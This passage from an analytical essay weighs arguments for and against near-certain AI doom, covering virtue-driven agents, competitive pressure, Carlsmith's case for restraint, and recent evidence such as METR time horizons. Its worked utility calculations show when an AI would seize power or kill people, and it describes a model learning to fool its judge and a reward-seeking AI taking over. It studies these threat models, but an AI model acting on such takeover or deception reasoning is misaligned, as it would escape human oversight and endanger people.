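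Another commenter asked why the models couldn't imitate the way people invent things. Human inventors choose actions by their results, but most also care about other people, so a good imitation would be consequentialist without being ruthless. Byrnes thinks that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. In his view, a model trained on the diaries of a thousand students would learn the mathematics and the mistakes that beginners make, but not how to create a new field. His claim is about progress that continues for centuries without human help, so a single impressive discovery by a language model wouldn't refute it.

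The most promising objection was that developers could keep training the model's character while it learned. A commenter who thought this had a better than even chance of working pointed out that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and often notice when achieving a smaller goal has harmed what they care about. Byrnes replied that character training depends on pretraining. If a model writes "I will be honest", honest text is likely to follow, because that is how people usually write, but a model that has drifted far from human writing may not follow this pattern. Developers could use a second, unchanging model as a judge, but Byrnes expected that strong training would then teach the first model to fool the judge, while weak training wouldn't be enough to pull it back. He also admitted that it was hard to argue about a system that nobody had described in detail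 and that he didn't believe was possible.

Byrnes's claim that there are only two explanations is weaker than the rest of his argument. When a commenter asked him to justify it, he mentioned conventional programming, which he didn't think could lead to superintelligence, and said that if another approach were promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about the next few years, but it doesn't establish that no other approach exists.

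Most humans are capable without being ruthless, though they may still be consequentialists. Byrnes believes that human brains use RL and planning, but that evolution gave them unusual rewards, including social instincts, that make most people care about others. So he thinks a non-ruthless superintelligence is probably possible. He is pessimistic because nobody yet knows how to build one and because, as he sees it, far more people are working on making RL more powerful than on making it safe. By "by default", he means given the present state of research, which could change.

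### Virtues and rules

Matt MacDermott's *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents* (2025) asks whether an AI that acted from virtues would be as inclined to seek power as one that wanted particular outcomes. Mowshowitz said during the Amodei dispute that it would, because power is useful for anything it doesn't directly contradict.

Whether an AI that values a virtue is a consequentialist depends on how it values it. An AI that values loyalty to its friends might want there to be as much loyalty in the world as possible. It would then be a consequentialist with an unusual goal, and it might betray a friend today to gain the means for a thousand loyal acts next year. But it might instead want to act loyally now, whatever it is doing. It would then have a reason to reject the betrayal that doesn't depend on how many loyal acts would follow. It could still accept power that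 came to it honestly, and might even seek some, as a good doctor may want to run the hospital.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people don't direct their actions at final goals, and that AIs shouldn't either. In its account, people take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, in which doing something well tends to lead to more things done well. A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing good mathematics. In the essay's terms, such an agent tries to raise the total score of its actions over time, but only through actions that score highly themselves. Suppose that stealing a data centre would let an AI prove a thousand more theorems. An AI that maximised the number of theorems would count all thousand in favour of the theft. An AI devoted to mathematics as a practice would reject the theft, because stealing a data centre isn't good mathematics.

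The essay claims only that mathematical research *plausibly* has natural boundaries that exclude taking over the planet for more computing power, and it calls the issue "nuanced". Real practices need money and equipment, and mathematicians apply for grants. The essay proposes meeting these needs through separate supporting practices, but admits that an AI devoted to supporting one person or practice might harm others.

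*Aligning to Virtues* argues, on more practical grounds, that AIs with goals about outcomes have an incentive to acquire power, which would bring them into conflict with people who have other goals or don't trust them. Fixed rules are safer but rigid, since something harmless when one AI does it may be very harmful when a million do. Virtues such as honesty and integrity can adapt to circumstances. An honest person, for example, tries to make sure that others understand correctly, while someone who only follows a rule against lying may still mislead them. The essay also suggests that virtues would resist corruption better, because a consequentialist can easily talk itself into a white lie.

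The essay acknowledges that virtues leave an AI more freedom in how it decides, which makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded. Some virtues also involve pursuing outcomes. One commenter points out that someone who deeply loves another person will naturally try to bring about good things for them. An AI that was kind in this way, and much more capable than people, might decide that taking over was the kind thing to do. To rule this out, its kindness would have to include respect for people's own choices, or some other virtue would have to restrain it.

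Two commenters on the essay argued about who should run the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety. One thought an AI unshakeably committed to honesty and fairness but careless about consequences would be a poor choice. A cold consequentialist calculator sounded pretty good to this commenter, because people care about whether planes crash. The other replied that a superintelligent calculator whose objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes and everyone able to build them. Both extremes are unattractive, but an official can be honest and fair and still calculate carefully how to prevent crashes. She is a consequentialist in her planning, but the pursuit of results doesn't override everything else she cares about.

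An AI like this official would select plans, and might work persistently towards its goals, without being an unrestrained consequentialist. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety gained from shaping an AI's motives will come from motives that make it reject going rogue as an action, rather than from its wanting the same long-term future as its developers. These motives must produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has an opportunity to do something dangerous, but they needn't resemble human virtues very closely.

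It is uncertain whether such motives would hold in a very capable AI. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that a morality of rules is "no royal road to safe AI", and notes that virtue ethics has no widely accepted formulation that yields straightforward predictions about safety. Tarsney and Gallow calculated how strongly agents with random goals would be drawn to power, but without such a formulation it is difficult to do the same for a virtuous agent. One commenter on MacDermott's question thought that any agent as capable as a human would still be drawn to power, because general intelligence only works by pursuing widely useful subgoals, but allowed that the attraction might be weaker in a virtuous agent.

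Mowshowitz is probably right that a virtuous AI would often find power useful. But Thorstad finds money useful and doesn't rob banks to get it, and Mowshowitz's argument gives no reason to think that a virtuous AI would seize power just because it is useful.

### Someone will build it anyway

Before trained habits came up, the pessimist in the debate about shaped cognition had argued that even if developers managed to build a powerful AI that didn't seek power, someone else could then build a strictly more powerful one that did, probably with much less effort. The other commenter accepted that this concern about competition was reasonable but said it was a different argument from the one Amodei had criticised.

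Byrnes makes a similar argument when he says there is a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AIs that can work out new things entirely on their own. He expects someone to make them eventually unless force permanently prevents it. A critic of *Aligning to Virtues* likewise thought that an AI committed to playing fair would struggle to beat one willing to do whatever its goals required.

This competitive version of the premise can be written in four steps.

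1. Developers could build very capable AIs that are not unrestrained consequentialists.
2. Unrestrained consequentialists would be more effective at things that people want.
3. So somebody will build one, despite the danger.
4. The safer AIs, and the people who use them, will not be able to stop it.

After step 1, the argument no longer includes the claim that capable minds must be ruthless. Step 2 is still a claim about cognition, but it only compares two kinds of AI, and it would be true even if one's advantage over the other were small. Steps 3 and 4 are about what companies, governments and customers will do.

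The pessimists have a good point about step 3, that only one developer has to be reckless. Suppose that 20 groups are able to build such an AI, and that each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 64%. If laws and inspections reduced each group's chance to 0.5%, the combined chance would fall to about 10%. The AI is the same in both cases, so finding out which is closer to the truth would require studying licensing, the supply of computer chips, and how much companies fear lawsuits.

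A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* expected the market to push the other way, because customers will refuse to buy unsafe AI agents and home robots. Customers will avoid products that visibly misbehave, but Byrnes pointed out that a smart and ruthless AI would cooperate as long as that benefited it, so customers might not be able to tell it from a safe one. The people most willing to take the risk might also be governments or criminals, who aren't selling anything.

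On step 4, another commenter thought that ruthless AIs might do a lot of damage without gaining enough power to take over, because other agents would recognise them and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes didn't think this would help, since he expected every superintelligence to be a ruthless consequentialist. Someone defending the competitive version can't give that answer, because that version grants that there could be safer AIs of similar ability. If such AIs come first or greatly outnumber the others, they could help people find and stop the dangerous ones. Safer language models might also help researchers learn how to make RL safe. Byrnes thought this would run into the same obstacle as human safety research, which is that people choose to spend most of their effort on making AI more powerful.

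Yudkowsky's argument in 2021 already partly had this form. He wanted a pivotal act because he expected other groups to have dangerous AI of their own soon. When Ngo wrote in a summary that methods for making AI safe "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected to "will". He said the methods were not on course to be good enough, but that this resulted from what people seemed to be doing and was "not an inevitability".

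## How strong a consequentialism does the doom conclusion need?

If somebody builds a very capable AI that chooses by outcomes, whether catastrophe follows depends on which grade of consequentialism the AI has. To test the grades, we can grant the rest of the pessimists' argument: the AI is far more capable than people, any goals it has are not the ones its developers intended, and it could take control if it tried.

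### A planner that wants nothing

An AI that only selects plans has no reason to seize power, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. It could still cause a catastrophe if someone asked it for an ambitious result and carried out the deadly plan it selected. Whether that happens depends on what people ask for, whether they check the plan, and whether the AI selects plans by any criterion besides success, none of which follows from its skill at planning.

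Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished planning from wanting in the comments on Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. To test whether it wants X, he suggested asking it which action would produce the most Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting consequences.

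Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a full plan for a hard task in advance, because the world is too large and chaotic. A biologist planning ten experiments, each with three possible results, would need instructions for 3¹⁰ sequences of results, or about 59,000. Someone has to keep thinking as the results come in. A commenter replied that people could ask the planner again after each result. This works, but the persistence then comes from whoever keeps asking. A person can stop asking, but if a program does the asking, the program and the planner together are an agent, as with Ngo's planner.

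Another commenter said that a person can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. One of Soares's defenders thought this changed the subject, because Soares never denied that an AI could plan for X without wanting X. He claimed that an AI good enough at hard and varied problems would want *something*. The defender doubted that answering questions would be its main goal. That may be so, but it is a prediction that capable planners will also have goals of their own.

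### Wanting what the prompt says

Christiano agreed that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but he thought Soares had overstated both the connection and the case for it. Language model agents already adapt their strategies to obstacles when given a goal, and a different prompt gives them a different goal, whereas arguments for AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano suspected an equivocation between two senses of "want". An AI that completes a long task wanted to complete it by definition in the first sense, but only the second implies that it will undermine people's safety measures to get what it wants.

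Another commenter said that people wrote and understood the program around the model in the language model agents of the time, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. The commenter compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term, since a firm can carry out a five-year plan even if the employee only thinks about the current week. But the commenter warned that this could change if reinforcement learning came to supply most of the agents' ability.

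A defender of Soares replied that an AI which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something. The defender wanted to establish first that ability at long tasks goes with wanting things, and then argue about whether people can see and control what an AI wants. The defender agreed that things would look good if developers could keep an AI's reasoning honest and readable up to human level and beyond. Someone else expected this not to happen, because people who trained their agents with a lot of reinforcement learning would gain obvious advantages and others would copy them.

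Taking the two questions in that order is reasonable, but it concedes Christiano's main point. The argument about long tasks supports "wanting" well if the word includes following a prompt persistently, but catastrophe doesn't follow from that. Catastrophe is much easier to derive if "wanting" means having hidden goals that people can't correct, but the argument about long tasks doesn't establish that kind of wanting.

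### How far the wanting reaches

Even an AI with the wrong goals may not pursue them very far. Soares says that a chess program wants checkmate to some extent, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. A commenter pointed out that the program does nothing if the opponent flips over the board. It overcomes obstacles within the game and ignores everything else. A more general AI would respond to many more kinds of obstacle, but it could meet the behaviourist definition whether or not those included its developers' decisions.

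The time horizon of an AI's goals matters too. If an AI wants a report finished by Friday and a takeover would need six months, taking over wouldn't help it finish the report. Carlsmith, the philosopher whose version of the doom argument Thorstad examined, says that dangerous ambition typically requires goals distant enough for gaining power to be useful. He expects companies to want AIs that pursue results over several years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build ones that care about the whole future of the universe. A few years might be long enough for a takeover, so these shorter horizons reduce the danger without removing it.

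Even an AI with a distant goal need not cause a catastrophe. In his review of Soares's essay, Byrnes describes three ways one could be avoided: the AI might also want to act with integrity, its want might not extend to betraying its developers, or people might decline to build it. An AI restrained in either of the first two ways could still be excellent at long tasks, which is compatible with everything Soares says about the connection between ability and wanting. Byrnes doesn't offer this as reassurance, and he expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default.

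A near-certain prediction of doom has to exclude all three ways out. If they were independent, each would need about a 97% chance of failing to give a 90% chance that all three fail. They aren't fully independent, since poor understanding of training could defeat the first two together. But a pessimist still has to argue that they will fail, and the behaviourist sense of "wanting" doesn't supply that argument.

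### One open-ended goal among a hundred

Catastrophe follows much more directly from unrestrained consequentialism. If nothing reliably overrides the AI's pursuit of its goals, and it can take control, it will do so whenever control serves those goals best. Even then, catastrophe requires goals that extend far enough in time or scope. An AI willing to do anything to win tonight's chess game might cheat or threaten its opponent, but it would gain little from acquiring the galaxy's resources.

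Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives reasons to expect AIs to have goals that reach far enough for the doom conclusion. He thinks a goal about the whole world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a messy set of a hundred goals, probably at least one has no such limit, and the AI can always do a little better on that goal with a little more energy. He also doubts that a lazy AI would stay harmless, because its easiest way to get something done might be to build a servant that isn't lazy. Finally, he expects the market to reject easygoing AIs. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another.

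Some AIs might have goals that take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI called Alex that takes over to secure its reward. In another version, the developers learn that Alex wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of getting 0, so they promise to provide the reward. If Alex believes them and thinks a takeover has a 5% chance of leaving it with nothing, it has no reason to try. The scheme fails if Alex also has one of Yudkowsky's open-ended goals, because nothing the developers offered would satisfy that goal completely. The scheme is also less secure with a superintelligence that is almost certain to win, since such an AI may trust its own power more than a promise.

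Yudkowsky's claim about open-ended goals also explains his answer to Amodei, that an AI with a hundred goals would behave like an AI with one. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, staples and giant clocks, but its interest in the first two fades once it has plenty of them. It makes some paperclips and staples, then turns almost everything else into clocks. From a distance, it would be hard to tell apart from an AI that only ever wanted clocks.

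### Dividing a million units

A small calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose that an AI controls a million units of resources. It spends *h* of them on people and the remaining *s* on something else, say molecular squiggles. Its utility is

U = (1 − e^(−h/10)) + s/1,000,000

The first term rises quickly and levels off near 1, so people are cheap to satisfy. The second rises steadily and reaches 1 only if the AI spends everything on squiggles. The AI does best when one more unit would add the same amount to either term:

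(1/10)e^(−h/10) = 1/1,000,000

This gives h = 10 ln(100,000), or about 115 units. The remaining 999,885 go to squiggles. As Yudkowsky says, the AI spends practically everything on one goal. But the term for people reaches 0.99999 of its maximum, so people get nearly everything that the AI's goal for them calls for.

If we remove that term and add ninety-eight more goals that have nothing to do with people, people get nothing. Yudkowsky is therefore right that having many goals doesn't make an AI safe. Safety depends on whether one of the goals concerns people, and even a weak one may be enough. If we multiply the term for people by a weight, the best division is as follows.

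| Weight on people | Units for people | Share of the goal satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 99.999% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 23 | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0% |

The result depends on the goal being easy to satisfy. If the AI instead valued every unit of resources spent on people half as much as a unit spent on squiggles, it would spend everything on squiggles. The calculation also ignores any downside to sparing people beyond the resources they would use. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have a further reason to kill people, since they could build a rival superintelligence. With a weight of 0.0001, the AI in the example gains only about 0.00007 by sparing people. If sparing them carried a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing everything else, it would do better to kill them.

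Christiano thought this risk would be negligible for a very powerful AI. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He put a trillionth of humanity's income at $100 a year, and said humanity would gladly spend more than that on things it barely cares about, including treating fictional characters well. Since sparing people would take so few resources, he argued, even a tiny preference for their survival or their death would decide the matter. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, not 99%, and thought wars between AIs were a more likely cause than indifference. Another commenter's rough numbers implied about a one-in-three chance that a misaligned takeover would kill every human, though the commenter later lowered the estimate.

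Yudkowsky agrees that whether a superintelligence would spare us depends on whether it cares about us. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he compares asking a superintelligence to leave us that much to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, and would pay if he wanted to, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to. This is a good reply to people who find the size of the solar system reassuring, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to care a little.

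The calculation also gives much less reason to expect that people will keep control than that they will survive. People get 115 units because the AI decides to give them that much, and they can do nothing if it later changes its mind. High-confidence doom covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, so a modest goal about people weakens the prediction that everyone dies, but not the prediction that humanity permanently loses control.

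### What a goal about people would have to specify

*h* stands for resources spent on what people actually want, and the pessimists doubt that an AI's goal would match this. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI with some humanlike values from one that has the full set of human values at a low weight. The formula above describes the second kind, and they expect at best the first.

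Suppose an AI picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences might also interfere, leading it to edit the people it is fond of, just as people who love nature would edit out the parasites if they could. Soares likewise told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to keep an optimised facsimile of them, which he doesn't count as survival.

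One answer is that caring about weaker creatures can include caring about what they want. A person who is kind to a cow tries to work out what the cow would like, and doesn't replace it with a happier machine. An AI that was kind in this way would ask people what they meant before granting a dangerous wish. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers wouldn't have to list every human value, since they could in principle build an AI that tries to do what people mean. They consider this far beyond current methods, and expect that such a goal mostly wouldn't survive once the AI began to modify itself.

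Their examples are better evidence that the future would be bad than that humanity would die out. People would still be alive in a world stuck with the values of the 2020s, and in several of the other examples. A wider range of goals would keep some people alive than would let them flourish, so someone could reasonably be more confident of a bad future than of extinction.

### Restraint that doesn't have to be perfect

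Carlsmith thinks much of this argument starts from the wrong requirement. In his 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motives need to be, he grants that an AI which optimised the universe hard for slightly wrong values would probably create a world almost worthless to people. He also thinks it plausible that current methods will give AIs strange, alien motives. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, not AIs that people could trust to run the universe. An AI with perfect goals for the long-term future might also take over, because it could do more good that way.

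For example, suppose that people are still in charge and doing well, and that the AI has 1,000 of the same million units for squiggles. Its utility is about 1.001, and a successful takeover would raise this to almost 2. If a failed attempt would cost it only its 1,000 units and leave people unharmed, it should try even with a 0.2% chance of success. The AI would still attempt a takeover despite its concern for people, although that concern would protect them afterwards.

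Now suppose the AI also dislikes seizing power, and that this subtracts 0.5 from its utility whenever it tries. It will try only if its chance of success is above about 50%. If the dislike subtracts 1, the AI will never try. Its open-ended goal still gives it a reason to take over, but the reason isn't strong enough.

Carlsmith finds this step missing in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that if one of an AI's many preferences is open-ended, the whole mixture is too. This shows that the AI would always have some use for more power. Predicting a takeover also requires comparing the appeal of that power with how satisfied the AI already is, how much it dislikes the means, and how much it fears failure. Thorstad made a similar point about how far an agent would go for power. Carlsmith thinks the book can skip the comparison only because it assumes an AI so dominant that it would give up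 practically nothing by taking over.

A pessimist can answer that if ten million units were within reach instead of one million, and the AI valued each unit as before, success would add about 10 to its utility. A dislike of 1 would then restrain it only while its chance of success was below about 10%. A superintelligence would have more to gain and a better chance of success. Carlsmith doesn't think developers should respond by making the prohibition absolute, because an AI that avoided every slight risk of breaking it would be of little use.

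The AI might also find a way around its scruples. If it refuses to lie, it may look for a way to take over without lying. People call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, and Carlsmith considers it one of the two most serious problems for his approach, along with getting the weight right. It is worst when the AI has many easy routes to power, because its scruples then have to block all of them.

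Carlsmith is more optimistic that the scruples could work without being exactly right. Image classifiers usually label a new photograph of a cat correctly, even though they don't recognise cats as people do and odd pictures can fool them. Finding the most cat-like image possible would be a much harsher test of their grasp of the concept. A goal about the far future resembles the harsher test, because the AI pushes it to an extreme. Refusing to seize power is more like labelling photographs, since the AI only has to recognise certain actions and reject them. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", which differs slightly from honesty in unusual cases. Such an AI could still reject every dangerous lie it had an opportunity to tell.

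This is a good reason to think that an AI's motives can be alien without being catastrophic. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is less reassuring about superintelligence. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, since people can still limit their opportunities to go rogue. He wants to use these AIs to find safer methods before anyone builds something much stronger. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people. Doom is nearly certain only if this plan almost always fails, and showing that AIs have alien motives doesn't establish that.

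*Humble Superintelligence* (2026) rejects near-certainty on similar grounds. It accepts a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, but holds that people might design one to be humble and cautious. Its second reason is that superintelligent AIs might preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity, as our worthy descendants. That reason concerns what would count as a catastrophe more than what an AI would do. Humility is more relevant here, because a humble AI could pursue outcomes and still hold back from imposing them. How much this should lower estimates of the risk depends on how likely developers are to build such an AI.

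### Does intelligence need many values?

The critics discussed so far accept that an unrestrained consequentialist is possible and ask how likely one is. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an AI devoted to maximising a single measure couldn't be very intelligent.

Heylighen starts from the number of possibilities an agent faces. A chess player with about 30 moves to choose from on each of about 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more options than chess, so an agent that tried to score every course of action by its effect on one final goal would never finish. He argues that living things avoid this because evolution has given them many separate values, such as thirst, fear and disgust at bitter food, which direct their attention to what is relevant.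 These values also restrain one another, as when an animal approaching food hears a twig crack and fear takes over from hunger.

He thinks that language models have absorbed a similar variety of values from human writing. A model that designs a paperclip factory picks steps that seem plausible in context, and feeding people into the machinery never comes up as one. He argues that if developers forced the model to consider only the number of paperclips, they would bring back the impossible search and make the model less intelligent. He also argues that an AI couldn't pursue "eliminating all obstacles" as a subgoal, because the list of possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots, is endless.

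Heylighen is right that no real mind can search everything, which counts against the idea of an AI that calculates the best possible action. But his own example shows that a mind can manage without many final values. Stockfish uses quick estimates of which positions are promising instead of examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, and all of those estimates serve the single aim of winning. An agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, and learned shortcuts towards one goal can provide it. A dangerous agent also doesn't have to eliminate every obstacle, since people have seized countries without first identifying everything that could go wrong.

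Dictators have the ordinary variety of human values. They get hungry, love their children and enjoy music, and some of them have still killed millions. Having many values moderates an agent only if some of those values weigh against actions that would serve the others. An animal's fear of predators, for example, can stop it from going after food. To stop an AI from taking over, at least one of its values would have to count against taking over and keep enough weight as the AI became more capable.

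## What do the AI systems built so far show?

Ngo, Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2021 and 2023 about AI that nobody had built yet. Since then, AI systems have proved famous theorems, finished software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, and broken into computers without permission. Some of the earlier forecasts are specific enough to compare with these results.

### A forecast about theorem provers

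In September 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo imagined training a system on theorems, perhaps with one part setting problems and another solving them. He expected that it could become far better than any human at proofs without having goals about the real world. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could reason in various ways without being very agentic. He would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks in complex environments before they could learn to reason.

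Yudkowsky extended his concession about theorem provers to something like the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He wasn't sure that a "shallow mind" full of memorised patterns could prove it without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it was about as intelligent as a village idiot, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also suspected that making networks bigger would not by itself produce a "GPT-6" that was a true AGI.

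On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

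Ngo was right that AI would go far beyond human mathematicians. It's harder to say whether he was right about goals, because he described a specialist, and Claude is a general model that people also use to write code and letters.

It is also unclear whether Claude is the shallow mind Yudkowsky described. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises coverage by Quanta Magazine, which quotes a number theorist as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. That could be the wide memory Yudkowsky had in mind. But mathematicians had prized the problem partly because they thought a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields, which sounds more like depth. They will be better able to judge once they understand the proof.

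Nobody has cleanly tested Yudkowsky's suspicion about bigger networks either. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but it didn't build them just by enlarging GPT-3. Companies now also use RL to train models to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky could say that RL supplied the deeper patterns that GPT-3 lacked, while Ngo could say that the models had learned from text how to reason before RL. Developers built these systems in a way that falls between the hopeful and worrying cases Ngo described.

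### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo's list of tasks is a more useful test because readers can use it to look for where the danger begins. The full list, from the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, has nine tasks to substitute, one at a time, into Wentworth's argument about curing cancer.

| Task | Does the argument work for it, in Ngo's view? |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly not |
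| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Granted for the sake of argument |

Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. He agreed that an extremely powerful optimiser would be dangerous whatever its task, even chess, so he thought that case was little help in predicting what the first AI to reach each level would be like. He hoped that the first AIs to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. He accepted that this gap would stop helping once AIs were capable enough to take over easily, even if they were still better at other things.

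The Riemann hypothesis had already appeared in these arguments. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly first suggested by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Bostrom discussed a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A commenter who replied to Ngo made a more modest argument of the same kind, saying that it would be foolish to attack the problem directly without gathering resources first, unless it was already fairly easy.

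In 2026, however, an AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and, as far as anyone has reported, took nothing that its operators hadn't given it. This settles one point in Ngo's favour, which is that people can get a proof of the hypothesis from an AI that doesn't seize power to find it. Anyone who expected AI to become dangerous somewhere between playing chess and proving the Riemann hypothesis set the threshold too low, at least for AI built in this way.

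This doesn't settle whether Claude would have seized power if that had been necessary. The commenter who expected an AI to gather resources first also said that an AI that already had enough would simply solve the problem, as a person would, and Anthropic has a great many computers. If a ruthless AI's owner gives it twice the computing power it needs to find a proof, it has little reason to steal more, so it would behave just like an AI that would never steal.

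Some of the persistence also came from a person. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of a model Anthropic had not released. Quanta likewise contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results OpenAI published in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In an account that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he began with ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The safety of the combination therefore depended partly on Alpöge. The OpenAI results are better evidence that a model can do original mathematics without someone continually redirecting it.

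Mathematics also offers few rewards for seizing power, since bribing or threatening a mathematician doesn't make a false step valid. The proof therefore fits the suggestion, made in reply to Ngo, that a hard task can be safe if it is isolated from the real world. A search for a proof does select by results, because the searcher keeps whatever leads towards a proof that the checker accepts. The proof therefore shows plan selection within mathematics and, to the extent that Claude kept going by itself, behaviourist wanting directed at a goal someone had assigned. It provides almost no evidence about unrestrained consequentialism, because the task gave Claude so little reason to seize power.

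In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet suitable for weapons but suggests that the same process may soon produce weapons-grade uranium. He expected the methods to work for anything with a definite test, including making better AI. Williams thought this might be totally wrong, and that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

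Yudkowsky and Williams disagree here about how far abilities spread, not about what the AI wants. Yudkowsky raised the same question with his red and blue cars. The next tasks on Ngo's list would help settle it. If the abilities behind mathematics and business have as much in common as Yudkowsky thinks, an AI that can found a billion-dollar company by itself should follow soon after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If that AI takes decades to arrive, Ngo's idea of a mind that is superhuman at science and mediocre at gaining power will look much more plausible. People have a poor record of predicting these dates. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

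### Longer tasks

In 2023, Soares wrote that language models seemed to want so little because they were bad at long tasks. Models have since become much better at such tasks.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, which it calls their "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January interview with a METR researcher, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. The models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well, because most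 of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains.

METR therefore added harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, they would reach a working year (about 2,000 hours) after roughly six more doublings, in a little under two years. Soares's example of a long task was a novel large-scale engineering project, which takes a team of people years. The tasks METR can measure are still far shorter, and a model that fails half the time is not reliable. But Soares's argument will soon face a much harder test than was possible in 2023.

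A model that completes a 27-hour task must get past many obstacles, so by Soares's definition it wants to complete the task. Longer task horizons therefore confirm his claim almost automatically, and it isn't obvious what result would count against it. The horizons would be the same whether the model had a lasting goal of its own or dropped every goal as soon as the user ended the session.

A critic in the comments on his essay had seen this problem and asked for a prediction that could fail. The critic first offered their own, that AIs would be able to do long tasks, such as writing a book with foreshadowing, without a general goal that they pursued from one situation to the next. The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that blinded readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, the critic was 85% confident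 that AIs basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which implies about a 60% chance of both. The critic also predicted that when the date came, people close to MIRI would offer a new defence of their views.

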